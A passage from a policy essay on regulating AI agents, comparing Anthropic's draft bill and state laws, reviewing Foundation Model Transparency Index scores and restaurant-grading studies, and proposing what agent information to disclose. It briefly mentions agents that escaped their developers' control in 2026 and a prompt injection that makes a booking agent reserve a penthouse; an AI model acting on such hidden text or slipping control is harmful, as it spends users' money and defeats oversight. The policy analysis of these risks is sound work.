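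Bullock, less hostile to Anthropic's draft than many critics, called it "pretty reasonable". He preferred its auditing provisions to those in the FRONTIER Act because auditors would work with a company continuously and have stronger rights to information. He also understood why someone who cares about safety might limit the government's shutdown power, since a president could use it against a company he disliked. Anthropic has reason to worry about this. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

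That concern justifies court review of shutdown orders. It is a weaker reason to stop officials from setting standards for auditors or for what companies publish, because those standards would be much harder to use against a single company. Under Anthropic's draft, if the required reports omitted something important about agents, Congress would have to pass another law to add it, and the states might no longer be able to act.

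### How strict should federal rules be?

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The government can't enforce the accord, and Perplexity and HubSpot didn't sign it.

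The best argument for light federal rules is that nobody yet knows which precautions work. Detailed requirements could become obsolete within months, and a company might spend its safety budget on proving compliance. Companies also want to avoid a different law in every state. Before Newsom signed SB 53, Meta, Alphabet, OpenAI and the trade group TechNet lobbied against it and asked for uniform federal rules, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). Anthropic supported SB 53 but also called federal standards essential to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

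Congress could still make uniform rules strict by adopting the strictest state requirement on each point, and companies would have only one law to follow. The burden of complying with several state laws also seems modest so far, because the laws are similar and each covers only a few very large companies. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's own.

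Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a floor. A floor would let states experiment with stricter disclosure, though it would lead to some duplication. This seems better than a weak national rule that states can't strengthen, at least while there is so little evidence about what works.

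The case for stricter rules rests largely on the events of 2026, when companies with published frameworks and careful system cards still lost control of agents, and some took months to notice. Mandatory outside checks might have revealed faults, such as the open internet connections in Anthropic's tests, that a longer published framework probably wouldn't have.

Neither side has paid much attention to companies that build agents on other firms' models. Anthropic's framework sets size thresholds that would exclude most of them, the White House Accord isn't binding, and California's recommendations concern catastrophes. The expense of full safety testing is a reasonable argument for exempting small companies. It is less convincing for HubSpot, which has billions of dollars in revenue and has already paid for a security test whose results its customers can't read.

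## Does disclosure change what companies do, and what should stay private?

The evidence is mixed on whether companies behave better when outsiders can see what they are doing, which is the premise of disclosure laws. Researchers have scored AI companies' openness since 2023, and economists have a longer record from public grades for restaurants, hospitals and schools.

### Three years of scoring AI companies

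The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models inside most agents. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators on which it publishes enough information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest set, in which 34 indicators concern what went into the model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and how the company tested it, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company monitors that use. Only one indicator, covering the agent protocols a model supports, is explicitly about agents, so the Index is more useful here as a test of public scoring than as a measure of agent developers' transparency.

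The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The researchers changed how they measured transparency during this period, so the rise and fall may only partly reflect changes in how open companies were.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the 2023 edition. In 2023, the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information. Companies disclosed something new on an average of 16.6 indicators. Readers benefited, but the companies were answering detailed questions from researchers, so the increase is weak evidence of what they would have published unprompted.

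Only nine indicators stayed the same in 2025, while 55 were new and some of the others became stricter. Four companies also received scores for the first time, all of them low: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the other nine companies averaged about 49, only five or six points below their average a year earlier. So roughly two-thirds of the 17-point fall in the average came from scoring a different group of companies.

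The averages also hide large movements in both directions.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | IBM |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Writer |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | The researchers |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | OpenAI |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Meta |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | The researchers |

Mistral's score fell the most, but its fall is also the hardest to interpret. The company wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and reports compiled by the researchers scored about half as much on average as those written by companies. The model assessed also changed from one that anyone could download to a closed one. Meta wrote its own report in both years, so its fall is better evidence that a company became less open. For example, Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4.

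Some companies stopped disclosing specific facts, which no change in scoring can explain. In 2024, OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but it didn't in 2025. AI21 Labs no longer disclosed how much data it had trained on.

There doesn't seem to be a 2026 edition yet. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated the third edition as the latest in October 2026, and the journal paper Wan and colleagues published in 2026 is a version of that edition.

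### Did the scores change anything?

After the researchers sent out draft scores in 2025, the companies that took part corrected or added to their disclosures, and the average score rose by almost ten points. Eight of the 13 companies now describe how they protect their models from theft. Earlier research found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about this. Wan and colleagues credit the Index with some of the new disclosures.

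But companies can decline to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30% in a year. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined. One company told the researchers its team was too busy.

The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions than consumers do. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but see little to gain from a very high one.

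A company can get a point for disclosing bad news, so a high score isn't evidence of a safe model. A separate scorecard from the Future of Life Institute looks more closely at conduct. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company scored above a C+ on it in July 2026, and that its evaluators found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments. Public grading didn't prevent that, though nobody knows what the companies would have done without it.

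### Grades in restaurant windows

Supporters of disclosure often cite Los Angeles County, which began giving restaurants hygiene grade cards for their windows in January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but diners had rarely seen the results. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported that inspection scores rose by about 5% with the cards. They also found that restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B, whereas revenue hadn't responded to hygiene before the cards.

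Higher scores could have meant cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. To find out which, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-borne illnesses with other digestive disorders, which restaurant hygiene shouldn't affect. They concluded that the cards had cut admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

Nearly 30 places around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, they reproduced the result with the original data, then extended the data from five years to 26. The longer record includes a large salmonella outbreak that hit Southern California before the grades began. As the outbreak faded, illness fell across the region.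 After grading started in Los Angeles, hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 17% both there and in the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline in foodborne illness in Los Angeles still stands out compared with central and northern California. They accepted that it is not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grade cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) question whether one county's grades could have cut illness by 20% across the region at once.

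The critics have the better argument, because neighbouring counties that went through the same outbreak make a fairer comparison. That doesn't prove the cards had no effect on health. Ho and colleagues warn in an earlier version of their paper that sounder methods can miss even a substantial effect, since a few outbreaks account for most admissions. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a later study with a more favourable result.

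Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, but the hospital data had been the main reason to think that kitchens were cleaner. Without it, the better scores could again be the result of lenient inspectors. *Fudging the nudge*, an earlier study by Ho, found grade inflation in San Diego. Similarly, an AI developer's published scores can improve while its customers are no safer.

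### When disclosure works

Even on a cautious reading, restaurant grades had advantages that most disclosures about agents lack. Every restaurant in the county got a grade on the same scale. Diners saw the grade while choosing where to eat and could walk to the next restaurant. A government inspector, who usually arrived at a random time, set the grade. Agent developers, by contrast, mostly choose and run their own tests and decide which results to publish.

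A buyer can't meaningfully compare HubSpot's list of security frameworks with OpenAI's system card. Shared tests such as Gray Swan's would help if someone also ran them on finished agents.

The reader must also be able to act on the information. An employer can choose another agent before it signs a contract, and an airline can refuse an agent access. A traveller whose employer has already bought the booking agent has fewer options, but she can still decide whether to give it her card. A short warning on the screen where she enters her card number would probably affect that decision more than a paragraph deep in a system card. *Digitizing Disclosure* studied the effect of posting San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores on the review site Yelp. Intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones, and a prominent alert on the worst restaurants produced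 a further 9% fall. Restaurants that got an alert were also less likely to get a second one.

Grading systems also need to be checked. Ho could test New York's grades because the city's detailed inspection records were available, and he concluded that its inspectors were too inconsistent for the grades to be reliable. His paper *Fudging the nudge* therefore calls for "transparency about transparency", so that outsiders can test a grading system. Ho now sits on the advisory board of the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

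A legal requirement may matter less than these conditions. Some cities in Los Angeles County let restaurants decide whether to display their cards, and Jin and Leslie found that hygiene scores there improved almost as much as where display was mandatory. They caution that restaurants may have expected the cards to become mandatory soon.

### Details that help attackers

Google told the Index's researchers that it withheld some information for security reasons. It said that details about training data could help someone poison the data, and that exact figures for computing power could help someone reverse-engineer a model.

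The danger is more immediate for agents. If a researcher published the exact hidden text that makes a booking agent reserve a penthouse, anyone could paste it into a web page. That is a good reason to withhold the text until the developer has fixed the flaw, but a poor reason to withhold how often such attacks succeed. An attacker can estimate the rate by testing the public product, while most customers lack the time and skill to do so. Wan and colleagues make a similar point about model theft. Google and Anthropic both cite security to explain other omissions, yet both describe their protections against theft at a level of detail that the researchers think poses little or no security risk.

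Results broken down by task are a harder case because they show attackers which tasks to target, but also show the traveller whether the weak task involves her card. Publishing them seems right once the developer has had a reasonable chance to fix the worst weaknesses.

### Teaching to the test

Publishing a score encourages companies to raise it, which doesn't always improve the product. A hospital, for example, can improve its figures by turning away the sickest people. Ho and colleagues cite research which concluded that report cards for heart surgery left society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients.

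An AI developer can train its model on the same tests whose results it reports. None of the 13 companies in the Index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with those tests, so readers can't tell how often this happens.

The usual remedy is to publish the method and results but keep the test questions secret, as Gray Swan does. This conflicts with a criterion in the Index, which gives a point to companies that publish the code and prompts needed to repeat their risk tests. Only IBM earned it. Publishing everything about a prompt-injection test still in use would soon make the test worthless. An evaluator could instead replace the questions regularly and publish the old ones, so that outsiders could check afterwards whether the test was fair. Random checks on the product customers use would also help, since a developer can't easily prepare for them.

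### Trade secrets

Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with the same sentence, saying that the information is proprietary. Google gave a more specific reason for withholding its computing figures. It argues that a number that seems harmless alone could reveal its approach to a rival who also knows the model's size, architecture and training data.

That argument is plausible for the most advanced models. IBM and Writer publish what their models cost to build (about $10 million and $7–8 million), but a company that spends far more probably has more to protect. But the argument applies to very little of what an agent's card should contain, because approval settings, stop controls and test results don't reveal a training method. The main exception is the harness, since its code and private instructions may be the most valuable things an agent developer owns. Even for the harness, the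 public description that Gertler and colleagues propose would meet most readers' needs.

### Reports too long to use

Companies' answers to the Index have grown longer each year, partly because the researchers asked for more detail. But few travellers or small businesses will read hundreds of pages about an agent.

Readers can use companies' disclosures without reading them in full if someone else condenses them. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns developers' documents into trading cards that readers can use to compare models and spot gaps in reporting. AI can do some of this work too. Wan and colleagues built an agent on Claude 4 to search for information about six companies and compared its findings with their own. For the average company, the agent found more information than the researchers had on 13 indicators and less on eight. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant,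 so experts still had to check its findings.

A summary can only include what the developer has published, so the developer still has to publish the long report. Information overload is therefore a good reason for a short first page and a standard format, but a weak reason to leave out test results.

### Costs that favour large companies

Large companies have lawyers and policy staff who can produce documents cheaply. Wan and colleagues think this helps explain why the biggest developers score relatively well on indicators about usage rules and privacy policies. If a law rewards paperwork, a small company with a safer agent could lose business to a large one with better documents.

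Company size doesn't seem to determine openness overall. Writer and AI21 Labs, both start-ups, came second and third in the Index. The individual scores average 41 for the six established companies and 40 for the seven start-ups, although the text of the paper gives a wider gap of 46 to 36.

Testing costs more than writing disclosures. The government inspected restaurants, so they didn't have to invent their own hygiene tests. New York City budgeted $3.2 million for its restaurant grading system, which increased the food safety programme's budget by about 19%. Publicly funded tests of common agents would likewise spread the cost, and a small developer would pay only to test unusual features. Lawmakers could also base the requirements on what an agent can do. A two-person company whose agent spends customers' money should test it more thoroughly than a large company whose agent summarises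 meetings.

### Who should see what, and when

These objections apply to different kinds of information, so a single rule for a whole report would either expose too much or hide too much. Where the main problem is timing, coordinated disclosure in software security is a useful model. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives it an agreed period to fix the flaw, and then publishes the details. The maker gets time to protect its users, and the deadline keeps it from ignoring the problem.

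| Information about an agent | Everyone gets | A regulator or authorised checker gets | What stays private, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version, tools, permissions, approval settings, stop controls | All of it at release, and every change | The same | Nothing |
| Safety tests | Results, conditions and sample sizes at release | The questions and full records | The questions, until the evaluator retires them |
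| An unfixed flaw | A warning, if users can protect themselves | Full details at once | The working attack, until a fix or a fixed deadline |
| An incident | A short dated account, then the cause | A full report | Details that would help someone repeat it, until the same deadline |
| Monitoring | What it covers and roughly how much it misses | Its design and known weaknesses | The design, while it is in use |
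| Harness code and private instructions | A plain description | The files, on request | The code, for as long as the developer wants |
| Risks from internal use | A redacted assessment, with reasons for the redactions | The full assessment | The redacted parts, until a set review date |
| Records of users' activity | Totals | One user's records, with good cause | Everything else, permanently |

Victims of an incident need their own notice, whatever the public and the regulator receive.

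The process for disclosing software flaws only partly suits agents. A software maker can often fix a bug completely, but a developer may only be able to make a prompt injection less likely to work. If the deadline passes without a full fix, the researcher could describe the type of attack and how customers can limit the damage, such as by turning on approval for payments, without publishing attack text that still works. One flaw in a model can also affect hundreds of agents, so the model's developer should warn the companies that build on the model before the details become public. Otherwise, those companies will learn of the flaw at the same time as attackers.

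Buyers never see a confidential filing, so it will change a company's behaviour only if officials understand it and have the power to act. That is a reason to keep filings confidential only where publishing them would do real harm.

Secrecy about trade secrets should also have an end date. Anthropic's worry about giving rivals a roadmap may be justified in the month it makes a discovery, but a year later competitors may well have found the same methods. A company could leave passages that reveal such methods out of its report for a year. Then an outside reviewer would decide whether publishing them would still do harm.
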